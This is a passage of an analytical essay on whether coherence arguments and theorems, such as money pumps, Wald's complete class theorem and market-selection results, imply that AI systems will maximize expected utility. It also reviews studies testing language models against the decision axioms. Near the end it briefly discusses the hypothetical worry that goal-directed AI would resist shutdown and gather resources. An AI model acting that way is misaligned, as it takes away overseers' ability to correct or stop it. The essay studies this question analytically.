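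An agent can have incomplete preferences and still violate this weaker condition. Suppose it follows Buchak's theory but hasn't settled on one risk function, and prefers one option to another only if the first scores higher under every function from r(p) = p² to r(p) = p^2.2. It has no preference between $450,000, which scores 0.45, and an even chance of $5 million, which scores 0.5 with the first function and about 0.44 with the last. But under every function, a 10/11 chance of $5 million scores higher than a sure million, and the sure million scores higher than the mixed gamble. In the ticket scheme, a sophisticated agent of this kind predicts that it would accept the exchange. It pays the $9,000 because the remaining $991,000 scores 0.991 and the mixed gamble scores at most 0.9901.

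## What follows from never choosing a dominated policy

Wentworth thinks critics of money-pump arguments are criticizing the wrong arguments. In a passage Thornley quotes in *There are no coherence theorems*, he points instead to results such as Wald's complete class theorem. Roughly, he says these results show that any system either acts like an expected-utility maximizer for some probability function or wastes resources. They need no trader, and they derive the agent's probabilities from its choices, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern took them as given.

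### Wald's theorem

Wald proved the theorem in the 1940s for statisticians, who need a rule for turning data into decisions when they don't know the true state of the world. The AI researcher Abram Demski explains a simple version in *Complete Class* (2018). It makes three assumptions:

- The decision problem is fixed. It has finitely many states, observations and actions, and a policy specifies what to do after each observation.
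- Each action has a given utility in each state. (Wald used losses, which are utilities with the sign reversed.)
- The agent may randomize between policies, and a randomized policy counts in each state for its average utility there.

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. By the theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probability function that gives every state a positive probability. David Pearce published a closely related result in game theory in 1984, though he was not the first to discover it, according to Battigalli's *Justifiability and Dominance* (2026).

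Half of the proof is easy. If a policy maximizes expected utility and every state has positive probability, no other policy dominates it, because a dominating policy would have higher expected utility.

The other half can be shown on a graph. Suppose there are two states and three options, (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6), where the first number is the option's value in state 1 and the second is its value in state 2. Plotted as points, the options form the corners of a triangle, and the agent can reach any point in the triangle by randomizing. An option that dominated (6, 6) would have to lie directly above it, directly to its right, or both above and to the right, and the triangle contains no such point. A straight line can therefore be drawn through (6, 6) with the whole triangle on one side and all the dominating points on the other.

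The points (x, y) on such a line all have the same value of p × x + (1 − p) × y, for some p between 0 and 1. If p is the probability of state 1, this value is their expected utility. Nothing in the triangle lies beyond the line, so (6, 6) maximizes expected utility for that p. In this example any p from 0.4 to 0.6 works. With more than two states, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line.

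Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, applies the theorem to ambiguity. Someone who decides as Wald recommended may have preferences that don't fit expected utility, but will always choose as if they were maximizing it. This holds even if they minimize the worst possible loss. A maxmin agent whose set contains every probability function looks only at the worse state, so it picks (6, 6), as would an expected-utility maximizer who thought the states equally likely.

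### Raiffa's coin

The conclusion depends on allowing randomization. In an example of Demski's, three options are worth (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1) in two possible states. The maxmin agent picks (2, 2) if it has to choose a single option. Neither alternative dominates (2, 2), but no probability assignment over the states gives it the highest expected value. If the agent can randomize, tossing a fair coin between the other two options is worth 5.5 on average in each state, which dominates (2, 2).

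Raiffa used the coin toss from the argument about plans A and B to object to ambiguity aversion. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) give a numerical example in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*. One urn holds 49 white balls and 51 red ones, and another holds 100 balls that are green or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on white than on either green or yellow. But if they tossed a coin and bet on green for heads and yellow for tails, they would have a 50% chance of winning whichever colour was drawn, compared with 49% for betting on white.

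The usual reply is that Raiffa evaluates the toss separately for each colour of ball, but one could equally evaluate it for each side of the coin. The agent then holds a bet on green if the coin lands heads and a bet on yellow if it lands tails. Both bets have an unknown chance of winning, so on this view the toss hasn't removed any ambiguity. Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, considers both views legitimate and gives Raiffa's a weight δ between 0 and 1. For a maxmin agent that knows nothing about the proportion of green balls, a bet on either colour scores 0, so the toss scores δ × 0.5. The agent therefore prefers white whenever δ is below 0.98. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023) explain in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty* why an expected-utility maximizer never faces this question. The order in which the coin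 and the ball settle makes no difference to its choices, though it can to an ambiguity-averse agent's.

Saito adds that Raiffa assumes people can commit to the result of the coin toss. Once the coin has landed, an ambiguity-averse agent may wish it could toss again or go back to white. This is the dispute over separability again. A resolute maxmin agent that scores each whole policy by its expected utility under every probability function in its set values the toss at 0.5 and sticks to the result, so Raiffa's argument applies to it. An agent that reconsiders after the toss has a reason to bet on white.

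Kuzmics and his co-authors tested whether people accept the argument. Each subject made a single bet. For some, the options included a coin bet, which the experimenters would settle after drawing the balls. Some subjects first watched two short videos, one presenting the reasoning colour by colour, as Raiffa does, and the other presenting reasoning from each side of the coin.

| Options | Bet on white with no video | Bet on white after both videos |
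|---|---|---|
| White, green, yellow | 45% | 58% |
| White, green, yellow, coin | 37% | 23% |

Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that ambiguity aversion appeals to people on reflection, because people bet on white more often (58%, up from 45%) when no available option dominated it and less often (23%) when the coin did. However, each group had only 54 to 60 people, and that increase could easily be due to chance. The gap between 58% and 23% is too large for chance to explain easily, but the researchers decided to test it only after seeing the data.

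### Which rivals the theorem covers

Wald's third assumption, that a randomized policy can be measured by its average, also matters for risk-weighted expected utility (REU). Suppose a fair coin determines the state, and the options are worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Tossing a second coin to choose between the first two gives an average of 5 in each state, so by Wald's measure it dominates (4, 4). An REU maximizer with r(p) = p² still takes (4, 4), because it values an even chance of 10 or nothing at only 2.5. It is then certain to get 4, whereas the second coin toss could have left it with nothing. Its choice is a mistake only if an even chance of 10 is worth 5, which Buchak denies, so using the theorem against her theory assumes the point in dispute.

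Demski sketches a way to derive independence instead of assuming it, by treating coin tosses as part of the state. But in this example the second toss would then pay 0 in half of the states, where the sure option pays 4, so the toss would no longer dominate the sure option.

Thornley objects that the theorem assumes completeness. This objection holds for an agent that can't rank a Fabergé egg against a wedding album, because no single number represents how much it values either one. But an agent whose preferences are incomplete only because its beliefs are imprecise still gives each outcome a definite utility. The theorem applies to this agent, and to maxmin agents, if they can randomize and stick to the result.

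### Two menus

Suppose a maxmin agent, again with every probability function in its set, may face either of two menus:

- The long menu offers (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6).
- The short menu offers (3, 3) and (10, 2).

It picks (6, 6) from the long menu and (3, 3) from the short one, because these have the best worst cases. Randomizing wouldn't improve the worst case in either menu. Picking (6, 6) maximizes expected utility if the probability p of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. Picking (3, 3) does so only if 3 ≥ 10p + 2(1 − p), which means p is at most 1/8. An expected-utility maximizer could therefore make either choice, but no single probability fits both.

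The Allais choices have the same structure. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes, each choice maximizes expected utility under some probabilities for the tickets, but no single probability function works for both.

Now suppose the agent faces both menus, the same state determines both results, and the utilities add up.

| From the long menu | From the short menu | Total | Total in the worse state |
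|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 6) | (3, 3) | (9, 9) | 9 |
| (6, 6) | (10, 2) | (16, 8) | 8 |
| (0, 10) | (3, 3) | (3, 13) | 3 |
| (0, 10) | (10, 2) | (10, 12) | 10 |
| (10, 0) | (3, 3) | (13, 3) | 3 |
| (10, 0) | (10, 2) | (20, 2) | 2 |

If the agent chooses from each menu separately, it gets (9, 9), although it could have had (10, 12), which is better in both states. If it considers the whole package, it picks (10, 12), which maximizes expected utility for any probability of state 1 between 1/8 and 2/5. The two menus are then one decision problem, and Wald's theorem applies to it.

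The agent still isn't an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. If we replace the short menu with its mirror image, (3, 3) and (2, 10), the maxmin agent's best package becomes (12, 10), which requires taking (10, 0) from the long menu instead of (0, 10). An expected-utility maximizer whose utilities add up would choose the same option from the long menu regardless of the other menu, because its probabilities come from what it believes about the states. The maxmin agent's apparent probability changes with the menu, from at most 0.4 to at least 0.6, though the agent has learned nothing about which state is more likely.

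Within a single decision problem, then, an undominated policy looks like expected-utility maximization for some probability distribution. A maxmin agent's behavior differs from expected-utility maximization only because that distribution can change from one problem to the next.

### Planning before the menu is known

The agent's choices from two menus can conflict even if it faces only one of them. Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, imagine an agent that leaves instructions for a stockbroker without knowing what will be on offer. In their version of Ellsberg's urn, a maxmin agent prefers a bet that pays £10 only if the ball is red to one that pays £11 if it is black and £1 otherwise. It also prefers a bet that pays £10 only if the ball is black or yellow to one that pays £1 if it is black and £11 otherwise. Suppose the stockbroker is equally likely to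 face either choice. Instructions to follow the agent's preferences pay £5 on average, whatever the ball's colour, and instructions to do the opposite pay £6. By its own maxmin rule, the agent should therefore instruct the stockbroker to choose the bet it would reject itself in each case.

Pettigrew and his co-authors argue that a theory that advises against following itself can't be correct. Because a defender may answer that the example relies on carefully chosen odds, they also tested REU on a wider range of cases, with two states, random utilities and risk functions of the form r(p) = pᵏ, with k between 0.5 and 2 but not equal to 1. In every case the agent would have preferred its later choices to follow a slightly different risk function, but they have no general proof for risk.

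The rules that allow gaps do better. E-admissibility permits instructions that follow a single probability function from the agent's set, and it permits only these if the agent is sure that what it is offered carries no information about the state. Maximality is equally strict if the agent also has exact probabilities for a wide enough range of possible choices. So an agent with imprecise beliefs that plans ahead in this way has to pick one function and keep to it. Pettigrew and colleagues wonder how much such an agent differs from one that had exact probabilities all along.

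A similar idea underlies *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, an online essay from April 2026, which objects that Wald's theorem starts by giving the agent a utility function. The essay calls an agent stable if, when it has to appoint a successor, it always appoints one that would act as it would. Its theorem is that an agent whose behaviour depends only on the lotteries in front of it is stable exactly when it maximizes expected utility. The agent with the million is not stable, because before the draw it would appoint a successor that refuses the exchange, even though it would accept the exchange itself.

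Both arguments depend on the conflict between an agent's plan and its later choices that makes the money pumps work. The essay's condition that behaviour depends only on the lotteries on offer is close to separability. A resolute agent, which does what it would have told the stockbroker to do, doesn't meet this condition. Resoluteness protects the agent, but if it follows maxmin, the more menus its plan includes, the more of its choices have to fit one probability.

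### A theorem without traders

Wentworth and David Lorell (2024) prove a different kind of result in *A simple toy coherence theorem*. Their agent acts over many steps, each action leads to a definite next state, and only the final state has value. Suppose a robot can go from any room of a house to any other at each step, but always stays where it is. If this policy is optimal, the kitchen must be at least as good a place to finish as the bedroom, because the robot stays in the kitchen when it could end up in the bedroom. By the same reasoning, the bedroom must be at least as good as the kitchen. This holds for every pair of rooms, so the policy is optimal only if all the rooms are equally good places to finish.

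If an optimal policy could reach either of two final states from several positions, but heads for one from some of those positions and for the other from the rest, the two states must be equally good. If such ties connect all the final states, the policy fits only a goal that values them all equally. Otherwise, it fits some goal that values some final states more than others. Wentworth and Lorell assign value only to the final state because any behaviour would be optimal for some rewards if every step could carry its own reward.

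The theorem avoids the objection that nobody will ever offer an AI system a money pump, since it involves no trades or adversaries. Wentworth and Lorell add that it extends easily to policies that are only nearly optimal. But they call its lack of uncertainty the most important way in which it is a toy, and the proof fails if the agent doesn't know which state it is in. Without uncertainty, an REU maximizer, a maxmin agent and an expected-utility maximizer with the same utilities would all send the robot to the same room, so the theorem gives no reason to expect one of them rather than another.

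The theorem does bear on incomplete preferences. A robot that couldn't rank any room against any other might also stay where it was, and the theorem treats such a robot as if it found the rooms equally good. Wentworth and Lorell accept this because, as in Wentworth's dispute with Petersen, they care about the preferences that choices reveal.

### What this secures for the alignment argument

The theorems support the coherence argument most strongly for a system that plans for everything it might face as a single problem, can randomize, and sticks to its policy. If such a system also averages over known chances and avoids dominated policies, it will act like an expected-utility maximizer. Wentworth's reply succeeds for a maxmin agent of this kind, and it doesn't rely on exploitation.

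Few systems will be in that position. A system that handles one task at a time may choose an undominated policy for each task and still end up with the equivalent of (9, 9). Two copies of the system, each choosing from one menu, would do the same, and neither would make a mistake it could have noticed.

The result is also a weak basis for prediction. Someone who saw the maxmin agent pick (6, 6) might infer that it gives state 1 a probability of about 0.5, and would then expect it to take (10, 2) from the short menu, but it takes (3, 3). Describing the agent as a maximizer was correct for the long menu, but it fails Bales's condition that the claim be informative about what the system will do next.

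Wald's theorem also doesn't restrict what the system wants, because it takes the utilities as given. A reader of *A simple toy coherence theorem* complained that people switch between two claims. The first, which is hard to dispute, is that a utility function can represent a system's behaviour. The second is that the system will look like a maximizer on the inside, or with respect to the kinds of resources that would make it dangerous. The reader saw no argument for the second claim.

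## Whether training and competition will produce expected-utility maximizers

A forecast of whether AI systems will maximize expected utility has to start from what developers and markets reward. A system that resolutely follows REU or maxmin can avoid being money-pumped, but developers may not build one, and it may not last if they do. Training could turn it into an expected-utility maximizer for reasons unrelated to money pumps. A system with plainly irrational preferences, meanwhile, could do well for years because nobody makes it the offers that would exploit them.

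### What immunity to money pumps is worth

Bales agrees that developers will work hard to make AI systems competent, but he doubts that this will make them fully immune to exploitation. An exploiter has to know the system's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the goods the scheme requires. If a system has cyclic preferences about a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can profit from them. The ticket scheme works only for a trader who can credibly offer a $5 million prize.

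Anyone who wants to take advantage of an AI system usually has easier methods than a money pump. Fraudsters lie, employers and governments use economic power or threats, and investors profit from knowing more than the other side. An expected-utility maximizer is as vulnerable to these methods as any other agent, so a determined attacker can switch to them if a developer makes money pumps impossible.

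Making a system immune to exploitation also takes effort that could have gone into, for example, improving its financial reasoning, which might protect its money more effectively. Finding the option with the highest expected utility becomes computationally intractable when a system distinguishes very many possible states of the world. The system can use a coarser description of the world or an approximation, but then it may miss details that matter.

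Bales adds a drawback that arises when one AI system designs the next. Suppose the designer has cyclic preferences: A over B, B over C, and C over A. To be immune to exploitation, its successor has to lack one of these preferences, so it might prefer A to C. The successor will then pay to exchange C for A. The designer prefers C, so in its view the successor is paying to make things worse.

Company boards are his example of exploitable decision-makers that survive competition. Majority voting can give a board cyclic preferences even if no member has them, yet boards in highly competitive markets keep using it. The comparison is loose, because boards vote partly so that shareholders will accept the result, and a program's internal procedures don't need anyone's acceptance. But it shows that competition can leave an exploitable procedure in place for a long time.

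There are some reasons to expect more immunity to exploitation. Ordinary events can present an agent with the same series of choices as a money pump, even with no trader involved. Bales also leaves open whether AI systems would exploit one another more easily than people do, for instance by reading each other's source code. His conclusion is weaker than the premise he rejects. He claims that AI systems will come closer to being unexploitable than they otherwise would, especially in situations that they often meet and that carry a serious risk of exploitation.

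A system that comes close to maximizing expected utility may still choose in ways that fit a rival theory. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) examines a four-lottery version of the Allais choices. Shifting the probabilities in the independence axiom's mixtures by 0.02 is enough to reconcile the usual choices with the axiom. By that standard, a system could make these choices and still approximately satisfy independence.

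### A push toward coherence

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, starts from a different objection, that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a creature that twitches on the ground may want to make exactly those twitches. Grace answers that a creature's preferences can conflict even if an observer could explain its behaviour as coherent, and that such conflicts give the creature or its makers a reason to change it.

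In her example, an assistant program agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, and finally takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership no better than the original $5 one. The program may have wanted exactly this sequence of deals, but if it wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change how it trades one off against the other.

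Grace thinks this pressure can come from the agent revising its own preferences, from the people or selection processes that produce it, and from competition with more coherent agents. She does not claim to know how strong the pressure is. Humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years. Grace and Bales therefore roughly agree that there is pressure toward coherence and that its strength is unknown.

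Her examples don't show that the push leads to expected utility in particular. The assistant values money inconsistently from one deal to the next, which REU and maxmin agents don't have to do. They may abandon a plan they ranked highest, but they can fix this by sticking to the plan. Grace guesses that agents usually come out of such reforms much as they were, only less conflicted. If an agent's exchange rate for red balls wavers between ten and fifteen blue ones, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting something else. By the same reasoning, an REU agent under pressure seems more likely to become resolute than to discard its risk function.

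### What an average score rewards

Training gives a more direct reason to expect agents that maximize something like expected utility. In reinforcement learning, developers score a system's attempts at a task and adjust the system to raise its average score. Suppose a task offers either a sure 0.4 points or a coin flip for 1 point or nothing. An agent with the risk function r(p) = p² values the flip at 0.25, so it takes the 0.4. Over 1,000 attempts it collects 400 points, while a version that always takes the flip collects about 500. Training therefore favours the second version, even though no one has exploited the first.

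This pressure exists because the developers average the scores. If they judged a system by the worst tenth of its attempts, they would favour the sure 0.4 points. The pressure also applies only to the tasks and scores used in training. A system may behave differently on other kinds of tasks, so Bales suggests that AI systems might act like expected-utility maximizers only in the situations they are most likely to meet.

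### Which traders survive

In 1992 Lawrence Blume and David Easley modeled competition between decision rules in a financial market where all traders save the same fraction of their wealth. They found that traders who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth eventually own everything. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a bet on heads pays even money. A trader who maximizes expected log wealth stakes 20% of its wealth on each toss. A trader whose utility equals its dollars stakes everything and is ruined the first time the coin lands tails. Both maximize expected utility, so a market like this selects for one utility function and eliminates all other traders, including other expected-utility maximizers.

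In *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), Alvaro Sandroni showed that when traders choose how much to save, those who predict accurately drive out equally patient traders who don't. Blume and Easley generalized this result in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006). They assumed that people can trade claims on every possible event and that the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits. Under these assumptions, if all the traders maximize expected utility, who survives depends only on their patience and beliefs, not on their attitudes to risk.

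The reason is that unrestricted trade keeps two traders' marginal utilities in the ratio

u₁′(c₁) / u₂′(c₂) = K × (β₂/β₁)ᵗ × P₂/P₁,

where c is a trader's consumption after t periods, β measures its patience, P is the probability it gave in advance to everything that has happened, and K is a constant. If the first trader has correct beliefs, the second has persistently wrong ones and they are equally patient, P₂/P₁ shrinks toward 0. Total consumption is limited, so the first trader's marginal utility can't fall to 0. The second trader's marginal utility must therefore grow without limit, which means its consumption shrinks to nothing.

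Suppose the traders bet on the toss of a fair coin every period, and the second trader thinks the coin has a 0.6 chance of landing heads. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, P₂/P₁ is 0.96⁵⁰, or about 0.13. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, it is about one in 730 million. But the second trader would survive if its β were 0.97 and the first trader's were 0.95, because its extra saving would just make up for its bad bets.

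Scott Condie (2008) showed in *Living with Ambiguity* that maxmin investors can survive alongside expected-utility maximizers with correct beliefs if the economy as a whole carries no risk. If it does carry risk, the maxmin investors generally lose their entire share of wealth in the long run.

For example, suppose total output either stays flat or doubles each year, with equal probability, and nearly all wealth belongs to expected-utility maximizers who know this and have logarithmic utility. A dollar is worth more to them in a flat year, so a claim to a dollar in a flat year costs twice as much as one in a doubling year. Now add a maxmin investor with the same utility function that considers every probability of a flat year from 1/4 to 3/4. At these prices it insures completely, and its wealth grows by a third every year. The other investors' wealth stays the same or doubles, which compounds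 to about 41% a year. The maxmin investor's share of total wealth therefore falls by about 6% in a typical year, and after a century it is less than 0.3% of what it was. An REU investor with r(p) = p² that evaluates one year at a time makes the same choices, because it gives the worse of two equally likely outcomes a weight of 3/4.

Neither investor has been exploited. Each buys insurance that it thinks is worth the price, and each becomes richer every year. Their share of total wealth shrinks toward zero only because other investors' wealth grows faster, so a reasonable rule can still lose out in this kind of competition.

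These results apply most directly to AI agents that manage and reinvest their own funds over long periods. Most AI systems own nothing. They spread because developers copy them and customers pay for them, and a customer who wants insurance may well prefer a cautious system. Blume and Easley also showed that their conclusions can fail when people can't trade on every event, which is always the case in practice. Competition among AI systems is still likely to favor accurate prediction, since customers generally want it, but it penalizes caution only where gains compound and the fastest-growing systems win.

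### Language models and the axioms

Researchers have begun to test the preferences of language models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked each question with the options in both orders and fitted a utility function to the answers. Among the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes.

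Mazeika and colleagues also compared the utility that each model seemed to give a lottery with the average utility of its outcomes. The difference was smaller in more capable models, even when they had to work out the probabilities themselves, as with the outcome of a future election. In these cases, the size of the difference had a correlation of −0.68 with scores on a test of general knowledge. This is the best evidence that more capable models come closer to expected utility. But we can't tell from an average difference whether the remaining errors are random or follow the pattern Allais found. The models also had to answer "A" or "B", so they had no way to report a preferential gap.

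Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested the claim of coherence more strictly. They took 100 of the same kind of outcome and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They then had models compare every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers an outcome to some statement, it should also prefer a better version of the outcome to that statement. A model passed on a given outcome and statement only if it never chose a better version over the statement less often than a worse one. Across 16 model set-ups, the average pass rate was 59.5%, although the models picked the better of two versions 97.3% of the time when they compared them directly.

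| Model | Pass rate without reasoning | Pass rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Letting a model reason before it answered helped in five of these six cases, while the largest GPT-5.4 model did worse than the mid-sized one. Ajayi and colleagues interpret the failures as intransitive preferences. Another explanation is that the models have preferential gaps. An agent that can't rank an outcome against a statement may choose the outcome over the statement, then choose the statement over a slightly better version of the outcome, without having cyclic preferences. Pass rates were lowest for religion and personal freedom, where gaps seem most likely. The models gave nearly the same answer every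 time they saw a question, but the researchers had turned off the randomness in their output, so an arbitrary choice would also have looked like a firm preference.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models on all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. For completeness, they checked whether a model gave the same answer after they swapped the order of the options. For transitivity, they looked for cycles in its preferences among three options. For continuity, they offered a sure $20 against a gamble between $30 and $10, raised the chance of $30 in steps of 5 percentage points, and checked whether the model switched only once. For independence, they checked whether a preference survived mixing both options with a third. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't.

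If the other questions in the independence test resemble the published sample, the test can't distinguish expected-utility maximizers from agents that follow rival theories. The sample question offers a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The first option is at least as good whatever happens, so REU and maxmin agents choose it too. The models were also instructed to maximize their monetary gain, so the test measures whether a model can follow an instruction consistently. That matters for competence but has little to do with the dispute about independence.

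Inconsistent answers can cost a model money. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reports that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper built working Dutch books and money pumps against language models in 2025. Such schemes are therefore possible in practice, although in this case researchers went looking for them.

### How models handle risk

Reasoning models come close to maximizing expected payoff when given the probabilities. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave variations on three pairs of gambles to 20 models and 360 people, and compared their answers with those of an agent that always picks the higher expected payoff. Among the leading models, those built for reasoning had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with this agent, and those built for conversation were below 0.5. The correlation for people was 0.14, partly because the researchers had chosen gambles on which people tend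 to depart from expected utility.

Ge and colleagues then fitted a formula with separate terms for how an agent weights probabilities and how randomly it chooses. When the models could see the probabilities, most of the leading ones had weighting terms close to each other's and to people's. They differed mainly in randomness, which was much lower for reasoning models. The weighting estimates are not very reliable, since a different version of the formula gave people much more distorted weights. But the result suggests that much of what looks like a non-standard attitude to risk in conversational models is inconsistency. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was the main cause of the difference, so models can move toward maximizing expected payoff without anyone exploiting them.

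In a different test, Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between investments described by their average return and its spread. The models had to answer with a single token, the smallest unit of text they produce, so they couldn't reason first. All 12 were risk averse. They almost never chose an investment with a lower return and more risk, and their rankings were nearly always transitive. But how much a model valued an option could change if the option was moved to a different place in the list or if a third, clearly worse investment was added.

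Buchanan and Foster describe the effect of the third investment as a failure of "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which is a different condition from the independence axiom about mixing lotteries. Their estimates assume that a model's caution comes from a particular kind of utility function. A risk function like Buchak's would also make a model avoid spread in outcomes, so the results show that these models were cautious but don't show which theory they fit.

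Among older models, larger ones made choices further from expected utility. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models from the GPT-4 era six classic questions about preferences, including one from Ellsberg, 100 times each. Claude 3 Haiku mostly gave the expected-utility answer to three of the six, while the larger Claude 3 Opus did so for none and mostly answered as people do on four. However, larger models were more accurate on questions about probability and evidence. Telling a model to act as a rational investor who uses expected utility helped only modestly. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback taught the larger models human preferences. If so, whether models move toward or away from expected utility depends on what developers train them to do, and the later reasoning models fit this explanation.

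### Stable patterns and noise

An agent that chooses partly at random can seem to violate independence even when its underlying preferences satisfy it. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) explains that this randomness biases the usual test, which compares two choices, against expected utility.

An expected-utility maximizer can show the Allais pattern just by making mistakes. In Yudkowsky's switch example, suppose $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 1.05. A sure $1 million then beats a 90% chance of $5 million by 1 − 0.945 = 0.055. If both probabilities are halved, the $1 million lottery is still better, but only by 0.0275. Small differences are easier to get wrong, so suppose the agent chooses correctly 90% of the time in the first case and 75% of the time in the second. It will then show the Allais pattern 0.9 × 0.25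 = 22.5% of the time and the opposite pattern 0.1 × 0.75 = 7.5% of the time. A researcher might mistake this three-to-one ratio for a systematic violation of independence. Asking the agent to put a value on each lottery is one way to check.

Ambiguity aversion is the most promising candidate for a stable departure from expected utility in language models. Tak and colleagues offered models a prize for drawing a red ball, either from an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls or from one with 50 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time, much more often than people do. One of these, the small open model Qwen3-4B, also treated known probabilities almost exactly as an expected-utility maximizer would when reasoning was turned on. A maxmin agent likewise avoids ambiguity but maximizes expected utility when probabilities are known.

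But the test does not rule out simpler explanations. Red was the winning colour in both urns, so a model that assigned red a lower probability in the unknown urn would also choose the known one. Ellsberg's argument needs a second choice, in which black wins. The prizes were also equal, so a model that was indifferent but broke ties in favour of the known urn would look extremely averse to ambiguity. Adding a dollar to the prize for the unknown urn would reveal this, because such a model would switch urns.

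Models' attitudes also change easily. When Tak and colleagues altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity in a direction associated with sadness, it chose the unknown urn more often. When they told it to act afraid, it almost never gambled, even at very good odds. One version of Olmo-3, another small model, seemed neutral about ambiguity but was mostly following the order in which the options appeared. A convincing test would have to find the same departure from expected utility across different wordings, orders and prizes.

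### Training on the axioms

Developers could also train for the axioms directly. Andrews proposes giving a model many artificial choice problems and penalizing it when its answers are inconsistent with one another. This doesn't require humans to judge which answers are right. He has not yet trained a model this way, but he works out three penalties, each of which is zero exactly when some suitable set of beliefs or preferences could explain all the answers.

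The first penalty is the largest sure loss per dollar staked that a bookmaker could impose on a model, given its stated probabilities. The penalty is about 5.6 cents for the ambiguity-averse agent in de Finetti's Dutch book, whose prices for the three colours added up to 83⅓ cents. Training would push a model with such probabilities to make them add up to 1. The model could do this by stating 1/3 for each colour and still avoid the ambiguous bets when it has to choose.

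The second penalty applies to how a model divides a budget between goods as prices change. It measures whether the model's choices fit any consistent ranking, so an REU maximizer would incur no penalty. Only the third penalty tests for expected-utility maximization. The model divides its money between claims that pay in different states of the world, and the penalty is zero if a single probability function and a single concave utility function can explain everything it buys. According to Andrews, nobody seems to have run this kind of test on a language model.

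He allows standards other than expected utility. Some people may want a system that faces real uncertainty to be averse to ambiguity. Economists have developed similar tests for maxmin and variational preferences, so a developer could penalize departures from those theories. Buchanan and Foster have already shown, in a simple case, that developers can set a model's attitude to risk. They trained an open model toward several chosen levels of risk aversion, and its investment choices closely matched each level.

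## What an AI that followed a rival theory would do

If developers can set an AI system's attitude to risk or ambiguity, they might hope to make it safer by having it follow REU or maxmin. Whether that would help depends on why people worry about expected-utility maximizers. Omohundro worried that such a system would resist shutdown and gather resources, because both help with nearly every goal. That reasoning relies on the system having goals, and it is not obvious that it also relies on the system maximizing expected utility.

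### What expected utility excludes

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that calling a system an expected-utility maximizer excludes no behaviour. For any system, one can define a utility function that gives 1 point for doing what that system would do after each possible history, and 0 for doing anything else. The system earns every available point, so it maximizes expected utility.

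Bales makes the same point about an agent that pays to trade an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for the apple again. The agent may have wanted each item at the moment it bought it. The claim that it maximizes expected utility rules out any behavior only if we restrict what it can value, for example by assuming that it doesn't care when it has each item.

Bales suggests that such restrictions could come from studying current training methods, or from general reasons to expect simple utility functions. One of his examples is a function that counts the chess games an agent wins. It counts wins at any time and place, without limit, so the agent always has a use for more computers and a reason to stay switched on. This prediction is informative, but nearly all of it comes from the assumption about what the agent values.

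Shah also imagines a world without chance, where an AI can predict exactly what each action will lead to. Anyone who worries about advanced AI should worry about this one too. But it never faces a lottery, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implies little more than that it ranks outcomes consistently, and a consistent ranking isn't dangerous in itself. Rejecting independence can't remove the danger, since the rival theories make no difference in such a world.

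The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy agrees that the theorems don't show that an AI will have goals, but she doubts that Yudkowsky ever said they did. She reads him as arguing that expected-utility maximization is the right mathematical model for agents that we already assume to have goals. She thinks these agents deserve the attention because they are the main source of danger from AI and the most direct means of defending against it.

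Kosoy's answer keeps the argument from being trivial, and its assumption is reasonable. Developers already grade AI systems on results, such as whether a program works, and this training penalizes a system that prefers some pointless sequence of actions. But Kosoy concedes that the conclusion has little content unless one also restricts the utility function, and her own model of a learning agent doesn't look like expected-utility maximization. The rival theories reject the step from having goals to maximizing expected utility, but the worry about AI depends mostly on AI systems having goals.

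### Goals, resources and control

An REU maximizer has goals in the same sense as an expected-utility maximizer. It values some outcomes more than others, works out how likely each plan is to lead to them, and follows the plan with the best score. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, a plan that succeeds with probability p scores r(p). Since r(p) rises with p, the agent always picks the plan most likely to succeed.

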